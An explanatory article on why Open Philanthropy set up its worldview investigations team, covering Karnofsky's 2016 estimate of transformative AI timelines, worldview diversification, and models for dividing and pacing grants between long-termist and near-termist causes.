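# Why Open Philanthropy built its own research team on AI timelines and risk

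## What was Open Philanthropy, and what did it already believe about AI?

Worldview investigations was a research team inside Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. From 2019 the team examined the debatable beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes, especially beliefs about when very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Open Philanthropy was already recommending grants to reduce risks from AI, based partly on a probability estimate that its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had published in 2016. People outside the organisation had little way to check that estimate.

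### From GiveWell to an adviser for large donors

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them, for donors like themselves who had money to give but little time for research. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, set up a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away most of their fortune in their lifetimes. Tuna spent a year asking philanthropists and advisers how to do this well. According to Karnofsky's *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (2012), she told GiveWell that its values seemed closest to her foundation's. The two organisations agreed to act as one team wherever their interests overlapped, while each kept full authority over its own money.

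Their joint project, GiveWell Labs, had a wider brief than GiveWell. It could look at any problem in the world, including those with no proven programme. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and dropped the word "Project" in late 2019, when it had directed nearly $1 billion in grants.

Karnofsky (2017) explained in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that, after separating from GiveWell, the new company would employ staff but would not make grants itself. Instead, it would recommend grants to Good Ventures or to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor directs gifts to charities. Tuna and Moskovitz sat on its five-member board. One reason he gave for the split was that Open Philanthropy did much more debatable work than GiveWell, and he did not want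 that work to damage GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. In a January 2018 update on cause prioritization, which means deciding which problems to fund and how much to give each, Open Philanthropy stated that the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision on how to divide their capital.

### Choosing causes when the facts and the values are in dispute

Open Philanthropy judged causes by three criteria: importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other funders and researchers were doing about it), and tractability (whether more work could plausibly help). The staff were also willing to fund projects that were unlikely to succeed. They called this approach "hits-based giving" and reasoned that a funder may back many projects that fail if a few succeed on a very large scale.

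The criteria do not settle every comparison, as Karnofsky showed in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) with an example about hens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at food companies could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of about 100 hen-years, or one for each cent. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a human's must conclude that the hen campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar, while someone who thinks that hens do not suffer in a morally relevant way must conclude that they do none. Very few values in between would make the two options roughly equal.

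Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of beliefs that favours one kind of giving and is highly debatable, perhaps impossible to evaluate. He defended worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, instead of funding only its best guess. His main argument rested on deep uncertainty and diminishing returns. In a small field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed, ten times the money might accomplish only about twice as much, so a funder could do more good by spreading its grants. He added that a funder with staff in several fields can change direction quickly if its best guess changes.

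By 2018 the most important division in Open Philanthropy's giving was between long-termist and near-termist grants. Long-termist grants aim to improve the odds that civilisation turns out well over the very long run. Near-termist grants aim to improve lives over a much shorter period, and are divided further by whether animals' lives count. Work on AI risk was mainly long-termist, and Open Philanthropy had not yet settled how much money each side should get.

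A worldview includes moral commitments, which research may never resolve, and factual claims. When powerful AI will arrive is a factual question, though an awkward one, and evidence could in principle change people's answers to it. Open Philanthropy had taken a position on this question several years before it set up a team to study it.

### The first look, in 2015

Since at least 2011, GiveWell staff had been discussing AI with the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Karnofsky published objections to the institute's ideas in 2012. By September 2016 he had changed his mind about AI risk, the first subject listed in his *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*.

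Between those two dates, in 2015, Open Philanthropy published a cause report called *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It classed the report as a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief look that helps it decide where to research further. The staff thought it plausible that people would build systems able to perform many or all human cognitive tasks within the century, and they described two main dangers.

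One danger was loss of control. They drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI put in charge of a paperclip factory that turns the Earth into paperclips. The AI does this by competently pursuing a badly chosen goal, without malice or misunderstanding. The other danger was deliberate misuse, for instance by a state that used AI for surveillance or to run its military strategy. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that such military uses could upset nuclear deterrence and that hardly anyone had studied them.

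The staff said they did not know when such systems would exist, whether they would act as agents with goals, or how fast they would go from below human ability to above it. For timing, they relied on a 2014 survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which many researchers gave a 10% chance that within ten years machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The staff had not vetted these judgements and said that doing so would be hard. They still concluded that large stakes, plausibility and extreme uncertainty together favoured preparation. The first question on their list for further research was whether anyone could get a better sense of how soon advanced AI might arrive.

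### The claim of 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an answer, and with it the vocabulary that the later team inherited. Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that brings about a change in the world as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He then offered a more detailed test, which a system could pass in any one of these ways:

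- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a change.
- It could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of the change, as a sufficiently advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

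Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a person can. A system that transformed one important branch of science but was useless at everything else would meet his definition. AI may meet a definition sooner if there are many ways to do so, and Karnofsky acknowledged that his view on timing depended on there being many ways to meet his.

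AI timelines are probability estimates of when transformative AI, or some other level of AI, will be built. Karnofsky estimated a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would be built within 20 years, by 2036. He was fairly confident that a "maximally thorough investigation" would also lead to an estimate of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would lead to one of 1% or more. Because he was predicting the result of research that nobody had yet done, his claim was unusually suitable for a research team to test.

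He wrote that without this number, Open Philanthropy would probably still have made AI risk a focus area, but would not have ranked it so high.

Karnofsky drew on three kinds of evidence, which he trusted to different degrees. He discussed expert surveys first but did not give them the most weight. The survey he thought most useful, conducted by Müller and Bostrom, asked for the year by which there would be a 10% chance of human-level machines. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky suspected that respondents were answering off the cuff, that people who enter the field are optimistic about it, and that they had not allowed for the money and researchers then pouring in. Because these errors would skew the estimates in different directions, he did not try to correct for them. He found trend extrapolation even less informative. The best available work estimated when affordable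 computers would match the processing power of a human brain. They may already have done so, and in any case the date revealed little about what AI would be able to do.

He relied mostly on conversations with three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all early-career researchers and close friends of his. They and three other young researchers drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. It was not clear that the list was long. Several problems seemed as if they might share solutions, and further development of deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data, might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's personal estimates put the probability at 10% or more within 20 years.

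Karnofsky tried to show that his estimate was more than a refusal to rule something out. He named findings that would have lowered it, such as a longer and more varied list of problems or more pessimistic judgements from the advisers. He also gave a probability of 5% or less to other developments that might sound about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

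These are reasonable defences of a modest number, but a reader in 2016 could not check the evidence behind them. Karnofsky had not published the list of problems, and he wrote that his view rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations". He thought an outsider could reach the same opinion of the open problems only by building similar relationships of trust with technical advisers or by becoming an expert. He was open about relying on trust, but his argument gave critics little to assess.

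Karnofsky's attempt to check his views with outsiders was limited. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his companion post to the 2015 report with the same main title, describes requests to speak with 35 AI researchers who had no strong ties to him or his colleagues, particularly likely sceptics. Twenty-five of the conversations took place. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, but most had also spent little time on the subject, and a few prominent people whom the staff expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky called his own position "highly debatable" and acknowledged the risk that he and his colleagues were in an "echo chamber" of their closest advisers and the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Years later, in a note on the meaning of "transformative AI", Open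 Philanthropy still described the 2036 estimate as very contentious.

### Grants ahead of the research

Open Philanthropy had begun making grants before any of this was published. It named AI a priority within its work on global catastrophic risks in March 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) records that Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity, in August of that year, nine months before Karnofsky published his probability. The grant was meant to let the institute fund more of the research proposals it had received.

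In the 2016 companion post, Karnofsky committed more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other cause. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 article, covered a grant for a new research centre built around the interests of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey spoke as the full programme officer for the cause. The largest AI recommendation in 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

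Karnofsky argued in the companion post that new fields grow slowly, so a danger 20 years off is already urgent for a philanthropist. He preferred grants that would be useful under many different forecasts, such as training more people to think about AI risk. His reasoning supports starting early, but it helps less in deciding how large the programme should become relative to everything else a funder could support. That decision depends heavily on the probability.

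### The announcement

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* conceded that cause prioritization had proved "quite complex" and might take many years to settle. A year later Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, announced a new function, "tentatively called" worldview investigations, as one of the organisation's major priorities. It had three aims:

1. Identify debatable views that play a key role in the choice of causes. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial likelihood of arriving by 2036.
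2. Examine the arguments for and against those views in a concentrated way.
3. Produce resources that set out the arguments on both sides, so that the staff's own picture became more precise and outsiders could understand and criticise it more easily.

The third aim addressed the weakness of the 2016 post. Karnofsky had not decided what the resources should be. His best guess was reports written by the staff with "reasoning transparency", meaning that a reader could see what each conclusion rested on and how confident the author was. He said he would count it as a major benefit if the work changed the organisation's views, and equally if it changed the views of people who disagreed.

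Nick Beckstead initially led the work with several others, and the organisation planned to assign many of its newly hired research analysts to it. Karnofsky warned that finding a good method could take a lot of time and experimentation. He set no firm deadlines, but by 2020 he hoped to have a plan for enlarging the team and fairly thorough write-ups, "not necessarily public-ready", on at least one or two of the most important beliefs.

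## How much of the money should go to AI rather than to other causes?

Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money first between long-termist and near-termist giving, and then among the causes within each part. The first step grouped AI with all other long-termist causes, and weighed them against near-termist causes such as malaria nets and cage-free campaigns. In the second step, AI competed only with other long-termist causes, chiefly biosecurity (protection against pandemics). An estimate of when advanced AI would arrive could affect both steps, but in different ways.

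### Three plans

Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, listed three plans that the organisation needed:

- (a) a plan for dividing capital between near-termist and long-termist giving;
- (b) a plan for choosing among long-termist causes;
- (c) a plan for choosing among near-termist causes.

He called worldview investigations "crucial" for (a) and (b) but less important for (c). If transformative AI is likely within 20 years, long-termist grants can achieve more now, and the case for funding AI over biosecurity is stronger. But that forecast is little help in choosing between malaria nets and cleaner air.

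Karnofsky also repeated what he had written in Open Philanthropy's January 2018 update, that the organisation was "reasonably likely" to recommend more than half of all available capital for long-termist giving. He added that yearly near-termist spending would rise significantly at some point, so he wanted all three plans.

Meanwhile, the grants grew. For 2018, Karnofsky reported recommendations of well over $100 million, plus about $70 million for GiveWell's top charities and for newer projects that GiveWell was helping to develop. The total was over $200 million in 2019. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* reported over $200 million again for 2020, and Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* reported more than $400 million for 2021.

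These totals don't show how the money was split, but Open Philanthropy's review of 2017 gives figures by cause. AI received about $40 million, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. Farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform received about $20 million each, biosecurity about $15 million, and GiveWell's charities and projects about $90 million. If AI, biosecurity, effective altruism and other global risks all count as long-termist, long-termist causes received about $70 million out of some $230 million, or less than a third. This is consistent with the expectation of "more than half", which applied to all the capital the donors would ever give, because the staff expected to hold a good deal of long-termist money for later years. A single year's budget is therefore weak evidence of the intended split.

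Karnofsky wanted to settle the split before giving approached its peak, because he thought it much easier to increase a cause's budget than to cut it.

### Why not fund whatever has the highest expected value?

The obvious way to compare causes is to choose one unit of good, estimate how much of it each cause produces per dollar, and fund the one that produces the most. If the amounts are uncertain, the funder can calculate an expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a funder gives a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a human's, and a 50% chance that they do not count at all. A chicken's expected weight is then 0.5% of a human's. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens does more good in expectation than one that helps 1,000 humans, while a grant that helps 100,000 chickens does less.

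Open Philanthropy called this the "default approach" and expected it to put nearly all the money behind a single worldview. Animal causes would rank first among near-termist options because there are so many animals. If future generations count, long-termist causes would rank first by a much larger margin. Karnofsky could not object on the grounds of risk alone. Investors diversify partly because they can go bankrupt, but he thought a philanthropist who accomplishes nothing suffers no comparable penalty, and he had written in 2016 that the organisation aimed to be neutral about this kind of risk.

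Karnofsky's case for splitting money among worldviews relied partly on his guess that ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does five units of good under the best one and one unit under each of the others. A funder who puts ten such sums into the best worldview gets 10 units, while a funder who gives one sum to each gets 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky said the argument works only if the worldviews have roughly similar expected value. A gap of several orders of magnitude would outweigh the gain from splitting.

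The split between long-termists and near-termists depends on whether that condition holds, and Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, thought that it does not. She discussed it in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, a January 2021 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. A committed long-termist, she said, might think the future 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Such a person would never choose to spend the next dollar on people alive today, since even a small chance of helping the future, or saving the money until a better opportunity came along, would look better. Diminishing returns therefore explain why Open Philanthropy funded biosecurity as well as AI, but not why it also funded malaria nets.

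The case for dividing money between the two sides has to rest on other grounds, and the 2018 update offered several.

The same beliefs can lead to opposite ways of dividing the money, depending on the unit used to measure value. If value is measured in improved human lives, a chicken is worth either nothing or more than 1% of a human, and even a 10% chance that the second view is right favours giving a great deal of money to chickens. If value is measured in improved chicken lives, a human is worth either fewer than 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, and a 10% chance that the human-centred view is right favours giving the money to humans. Karnofsky found the first method more natural but could name no clear principle for preferring it. He thought the same problem arose when comparing people who already exist with happy people who might never be born.

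Second, many people reject long-termism because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculation about the distant future. An expected-value calculation dominated by a speculative number cannot fairly test whether that distrust is justified, because anyone who relies on the calculation has already set the distrust aside.

Open Philanthropy also had practical reasons not to fund only long-termist causes. A funder that did so might never observe whether its grants worked, and would struggle to learn or build a track record. Cotra described Open Philanthropy as a bet on careful, large-scale philanthropy, and did not want the whole bet to fail because one kind of giving failed. Karnofsky would have been uncomfortable giving nothing to known, outstanding ways of helping poor people in order to save money for speculative projects such as those on AI, and his fellow board members shared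 this intuition. The organisation therefore expected to set aside about 10% of its capital for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant following GiveWell's recommendations.

Someone who wants to do the most good can still object that all this amounts to discomfort with an argument nobody has refuted. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, pointed to a recent paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson that defended "fanaticism", or going all in on one view. Cotra did not claim to have a rigorous philosophical answer. She had once been more willing to accept the argument that the chance of settling space outweighs everything else. But the same style of reasoning led her to stranger questions, such as whether our world is a simulation run by a much larger civilisation. She compared it to "a train going to crazy town". Once she found a stop where she wanted to get off, she had more sympathy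 for people who got off earlier. This is a fairly good reason to be modest about one's own reasoning, but it does not show that near-termists are right.

### Setting the shares

A funder that decides to diversify still has to choose what percentage of its money goes to each cause. An even split is simple, but Karnofsky called it "blunt and unprincipled". Cotra described three better ways to set the percentages and wanted to combine them.

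One approach is to divide money according to how plausible the funder finds each worldview. Another is to give more to the worldview with more at stake. Karnofsky gave the example of a funder who is 80% confident in one worldview and 20% confident in another, but whose opportunities under the second are 1,000 times better if it is correct. He expected that such a difference would increase the second worldview's share, but that he would not give it all the money.

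The third is what Karnofsky called a fairness agreement. In this thought experiment, one person represents each worldview, and they bargain before anyone knows much about the world. The long-termist and the near-termist might agree that the long-termist gets extra money if the risk of permanent collapse within a century turns out to be above some level, and that the near-termist does if it turns out to be below some lower level. Both would expect to gain, since each would have more money when it could do the most good by that person's standards. The funder then acts as if they had made this agreement.

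Research on AI can affect the first step through fairness agreements. Karnofsky argued that if Open Philanthropy's views on transformative AI were correct, the present was an unusually good time to influence the long run, and long-termist giving deserved a larger share. Cotra proposed a forward-looking agreement to give the long-termist side more if AI risk turns out to be larger, or easier to reduce, than the staff currently believe.

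Wiblin objected that any such bargain needs an arbitrary starting point. Among other ideas, Cotra suggested asking what had surprised GiveWell and Open Philanthropy staff after they entered the field around 2010, such as how cheaply campaigns could help chickens. Wiblin asked why the staff's expectations should carry special authority. Cotra agreed that the procedure was messy and suggested using it for perhaps a quarter of the money.

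He raised another difficulty for any team whose findings can change budgets. Someone who cares only about farm animals, and already struggles to find good uses for a quarter of the money, would gain little from getting all of it and could lose what she has, so she would prefer the funder to stop doing research. Cotra accepted the logic from that narrow point of view but found it odd, since further thought should lead to better conclusions.

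In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the episode (Eevee, 2021), a commenter called MichaelA argued that Cotra had tied long-termism too closely to the "total view", on which creating a happy person is about as good as saving a life. Someone who rejects that view can still want to prevent a permanent tyranny or vast suffering in the future, and long-termists can also care about animals. MichaelA later reported that Cotra basically agreed. Karnofsky had already allowed for both possibilities in 2018. He grouped long-termists who count animals with those who do not because they would make much the same grants, and he thought that long-termism without the total view required even more confidence in speculation. The objection still affects the budget, because a funder who doubts the total view has less reason to cut the long-termist share if long-termism does not depend on it.

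The staff disagreed less about how to divide the money than the philosophical debate might suggest. Cotra doubted that the shares her most and least long-termist colleagues gave to long-termism would differ by much more than a factor of two. She also said that by 2021 the organisation was moving from three large worldviews towards perhaps 10 or 20 smaller categories. The staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each category in its own units, then argue about qualities that the estimates missed, such as how quickly they would notice a mistake.

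### An illustration with numbers

The illustrative calculation below uses invented inputs except where noted. It multiplies the chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years, the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the share of that danger that $1 billion of grants would remove.

Suppose that transformative AI, if it comes, has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that $1 billion removes one hundredth of that risk. Suppose also that 7.5 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, so a catastrophe would destroy 300 billion years of life, not counting future generations. With a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives in time, $1 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10% × 10% × 1%, or one in 10,000, which saves 30 million years of life on average.

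The benchmark for global health is Karnofsky's 2016 figure of about $100 per year of life saved. At that price, $1 billion would save about 10 million years of life.

| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Fall in the chance of catastrophe from $1 billion | Expected years of life saved | Compared with $1 billion for global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.002% | 6 million | 0.6 times as good |
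| 10% | 0.01% | 30 million | 3 times as good |
| 30% | 0.03% | 90 million | 9 times as good |

AI and global health are equal on this metric when the chance is about 3.3%. A funder that followed only this metric would give AI nothing at 2% and would prefer it to global health at 10% or 30%. The break-even point falls between Karnofsky's two lower bounds from 2016, 1% and 10%, so on these assumptions the research could have reversed the ranking without disproving the more cautious bound.

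The third factor is probably the least certain of the three. If $1 billion removed only a thousandth of the danger, AI would fall just short of the benchmark even at 30%. Better timeline estimates would not correct an error in this factor.

Counting future generations changes the calculation much more. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that there was a substantial chance, easily over 10%, that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than a simple count of lives saved today implies. Multiplying the last column by a trillion, or by a tenth of that to allow for doubt, puts AI far ahead in every row. A funder with a single metric would then favour AI over global health whether the chance was 2% or 30%, and the timelines research could not affect the first step.

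Diversification gives a different result. Suppose the budget is $200 million a year, with half always going to long-termist giving and a quarter always going to near-termist giving. A fairness agreement governs the remaining quarter, the proportion Cotra suggested. Suppose this quarter goes entirely to the near-termist side when the chance of transformative AI is 2%, is split equally at 10%, and goes entirely to the long-termist side at 30%. Long-termist giving is then $100 million, $125 million or $150 million, so a fifteenfold rise in the estimate increases it by half. The rest of the money does not move because its allocation depends on moral views, doubts about method and practical benefits, which a forecast about AI does not change.

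AI's share of the long-termist money could move much more. No agreement between worldviews stops biosecurity's funding from moving to AI, since the same people value both causes for the same reason. Diminishing returns limit the shift somewhat. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy probably considered AI the bigger problem, but expected its last dollars there to do less good than they could do in biosecurity. The organisation also shifted money slowly, because it kept each cause's budget fairly stable so that specialist staff could plan, and preferred to spread large changes, especially cuts, over several years.

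### Why near-termist giving had its own team

Plan (c) went to Alexander Berger, who had previously looked after Open Philanthropy's smaller programmes in American policy, such as immigration and land use. Karnofsky wrote in the 2019 review that this plan needed "a fundamentally different kind of team and set of investigations". Berger ran a job search and hired two research fellows, Peter Favaloro and Zachary Robinson. Their main task was to find out how likely the organisation was to find many grants that did more good in the near term than GiveWell's top charities. The answer would help determine which causes to enter and how much to spend each year.

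One team could not easily do both jobs because, as Cotra described it, the daily work on the two sides was very different. The long-termist staff had chosen some causes in which only about ten people were working, and spent much of their effort persuading others that the work was worth doing. The near-termist staff had a list of hundreds of possible causes, such as air pollution in India or migration from poor to middle-income countries, and calculated how many lives each could improve per dollar. Cotra compared the long-termist team to philosophers and the near-termist team, which used numerical estimates far more often, to economists.

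By the end of 2020, Favaloro and a colleague on Berger's side, Saarthak Gupta, had built a model of how much to spend each year on near-termist causes, which informed a decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities. Berger's staff had also begun to investigate South Asian air quality, global health research and development, and education in low-income countries, and hoped to recruit programme officers for new causes in 2021. They wanted to replace the name "near-termist" because they saw the category less as a belief about population ethics or timelines than as a preference for strong evidence, results that people could verify within their lifetimes, and work that allowed them to change course. When Open Philanthropy later promoted Berger to co-chief executive, the work he oversaw was called Global Health and Wellbeing.

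The two teams were not completely separate. The worldview investigations team planned to keep studying AI in 2021, but it had also taken on two questions for near-termist giving: how much a year of healthy life is worth in economic terms, and how far the benefits of economic growth spread.

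## Should the money be spent now or held back?

In 2018 Open Philanthropy's staff considered whether to expand the near-termist budgets or save money for long-termist work. They tentatively expected to recommend large sums for long-termist work, but Karnofsky described it as "less shovel-ready". In his review of that year, he reported that the staff had chosen for now to "err on the side of holding more money in reserve". They would keep most budgets at existing levels while they became more confident about their priorities. He expected to avoid major growth in total giving in 2019 and wrote that it could be several more years before giving rose significantly.

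The reserve gave the new worldview investigations team time to work. But GiveWell's charities could have used more money straight away, so to justify the delay, Karnofsky needed some reason to think the saved money would do more good later.

### The last-dollar test

The staff approached this problem by considering the "last dollar", the least valuable grant that a funder expects to make before its money runs out. Cotra explained in her 80,000 Hours interview that a funder that gives away a dollar today can't spend it on that last grant, so each year it should fund everything that does more good than the last dollar and keep the rest.

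Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $3 million and every grant costs $1 million. Grants worth 9, 4 and 2 units of good are available this year, and grants worth 7 and 5 will be available in ten years. Ignoring investment returns, the funder should choose the grants worth 9, 7 and 5, which means spending $1 million now and holding $2 million. It turns down the grant worth 4 because the same $1 million will later fund one worth 5. If the funder learns that the later grants will never become available, it should make all three of this year's grants, even the one worth 2. It should do the same if it believes that transformative AI will arrive within ten years and make later grants useless.

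In the first version of the test, in 2015, Open Philanthropy assumed that its last dollar would go to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and could absorb almost any sum. GiveWell estimated that its other top charities did three to seven times as much good per dollar, so by this test it was better to give them as much as the annual budget allowed, which was 5% of available capital.

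A year later Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, tentatively reversed this conclusion. He could imagine four ways in which billions of dollars' worth of better opportunities might appear:

- the staff might come to give much more weight to the far future;
- they might do the same for animals;
- a single cause, such as AI risk or biosecurity, might become able to use far more money;
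- something that nobody had foreseen might turn up.

As a rough illustration, he gave each of the four possibilities an independent 10% chance of producing a last dollar five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Since 34% of 5 is 1.7, the last dollar beats the top charities on average even if it is worthless in all other cases. The argument did not depend on AI, because without the third possibility the chance is still 27% and the last dollar is about 1.4 times as good on average.

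The 10% figures were guesses, and Karnofsky called his conclusion "very tentative, unstable". Taken literally, it meant giving GiveWell's charities as little as possible. The opposite conclusion would have meant giving them as much as possible, and the difference could exceed $100 million a year. Karnofsky did not want the budget to swing between the two whenever his opinion changed, so he recommended $50 million, about the same as the year before. He regretted not having spent more of 2016 on the last-dollar question.

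### What could the last long-termist dollar buy?

Long-termist staff had no yardstick like GiveWell's charities, which near-termist staff could use, and they did not know whether their causes could absorb all the capital. Cotra therefore looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a single project that could use a very large sum without a steep fall in returns. AI was unsuitable because the field was small and most of its work was thinking, which costs little. Climate change seemed substantially less promising than AI or biosecurity from a long-termist point of view. She settled on biosecurity, where laboratories, manufacturing and stockpiles are expensive.

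The project would pay for faster responses to new diseases. Cotra said that developing a vaccine or antiviral drug for a new pathogen and starting to distribute it took several months to a year, and that heavy spending might cut this to a month or a few weeks. The money could go to vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses, or to equipment for sequencing a virus where the first patient falls ill. She assumed that civilisation would develop these abilities eventually and that grants would only bring the date forward, say from 2041 to 2040. The benefit was then some fraction of one year's existential risk from pandemics, meaning the risk that a pandemic would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

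Cotra's estimate came to roughly $200 trillion per world saved. The figure is billions of dollars divided by a very small reduction in risk, which works out to a one in 200,000 lower chance of catastrophe for each $1 billion spent. She thought this was "quite good" in a cosmic sense, since $200 trillion was less than two years of the world's economic output. She intended the estimate to be conservative and expected money spent on AI to do more good.

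Whether the price is good depends on how much future generations count. If only the roughly 300 billion years of life left to people now alive count, each year saved costs about $670, nearly seven times the $100 benchmark for global health. If future generations count for much, the biosecurity project is far more cost-effective. Cotra's estimate reassured the staff that long-termists could spend a great deal of money without wasting it by their own standards, but it gave them no way to decide how much to take from near-termist causes.

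When she gave the interview, Cotra was just starting a second estimate, for AI. This time she wanted a best guess about how the staff would actually spend most of the money, so she was considering about ten projects that could each take a tenth of it. In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2021, she said she was working on AI threat models, which are specific accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and on how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. The two tasks are linked because estimating the cost of reducing a danger requires some account of how it would come about. She gave no provisional figure for AI in the interview or the question session.

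The missing number made little difference to grants at the time. Cotra said the long-termist staff wanted to fund basically everything better than the last dollar, but were finding substantially fewer such opportunities than they would have liked. When someone asked what she would do with $10 billion of her own, she said there were not $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to support then, and that she expected more and better ones in the medium term. So by 2021 the long-termist money was in reserve mostly because the staff had too few people and projects to fund.

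### A spending model for near-termist giving

Favaloro and Gupta could build a fuller model for the near-termist side because GiveWell had spent more than a decade estimating what such grants achieve. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky listed four of its inputs:

- how quickly grants get worse as the funder spends more within a year;
- how quickly good opportunities disappear as the world improves;
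- how quickly other donors increase their giving;
- what return the funder expects on its investments.

All four inputs are uncertain, so Favaloro and Gupta used a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with different random values and compares the results.

In the model Cotra described, the money grows in the market by some percentage a year, while the opportunities to do good shrink by some percentage a year. If both rates are constant, the best plan is to give away the same fraction of the remaining money every year. That fraction could be zero, in which case the funder should save indefinitely, or so high that the funder should spend as fast as it can. It could also fall in between, so that the funder gives away some of its investment income and leaves the original sum alone. The model also allowed for a deadline, such as the end of Tuna's and Moskovitz's lifetimes.

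Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, later applied the last-dollar test to 50 years of possible grants. A funder would rank them all by how much good each does per dollar, discounting the cost of later ones because money invested today will have grown by then. The last grant it could afford would set the "bar" that every other grant must meet. Since nobody can write such a list, the staff used a simulation with rough assumptions. By 2022 its results implied spending about 8–10% a year of the remaining assets intended for work like that of GiveWell's charities.

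The model's first important use was the $100 million allocation to GiveWell's charities and projects at the end of 2020. In *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Karnofsky (2020) explained that the staff started from the 10% share for "straightforward charity", so the model dealt only with how quickly to give that share. Favaloro and Gupta also allowed for GiveWell's expectation that it would find better opportunities in the coming years, which favoured gradual growth over a sudden jump.

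A wide range of spending levels turned out to be almost equally good. Karnofsky and his colleagues took account of Tuna and Moskovitz's preference for spending faster, other things being equal, and recommended $100 million, a round number at the top of the range. The figure therefore reflected the donors' preference as much as the calculation. If the model was right, a moderate error in the amount would have done little harm.

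Cotra did not think spending a constant fraction suited AI. She expected the best opportunities to come roughly five or ten years before transformative AI. Much earlier than that, there would be fewer people to support, funders would know less about what form the technology would take, and later events might cancel out the effects of their grants. After that window, so much money might have entered the field that Open Philanthropy's dollars would add less. A funder who accepts this view needs to estimate when transformative AI will arrive to decide when spending should peak.

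### Holding a dollar for one year

A simple formula shows how beliefs about AI affect the choice between spending and waiting. It is an illustration and not Open Philanthropy's own model. Compared with a dollar spent today, a dollar held for one year is worth

(1 + r)(1 + g)(1 − h).

Here r is the return on investments, g is the yearly increase in how much good a dollar of grants can do, and h is the chance that transformative AI arrives that year and makes the money useless. If the result is above 1, the funder should wait.

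| Return (r) | Improvement in grants (g) | Chance of AI that year (h) | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 1% | 1.04 | Hold |
| 5% | 0% | 7% | 0.98 | Spend |
| 5% | 10% | 7% | 1.07 | Hold |
| 5% | −5% | 0% | 0.998 | Almost equal |

With a 5% return and no change in the quality of grants, the two choices balance when h is about 4.8%. A 4.8% chance every year compounds to about 62% over 20 years, far above Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10%, or about 0.5% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Cotra's estimate in the interview was 12–15% by 2036, or about 1% a year. On these assumptions, neither estimate is a reason to spend sooner. The team's research would have had to produce a much shorter timeline to reverse the decision.

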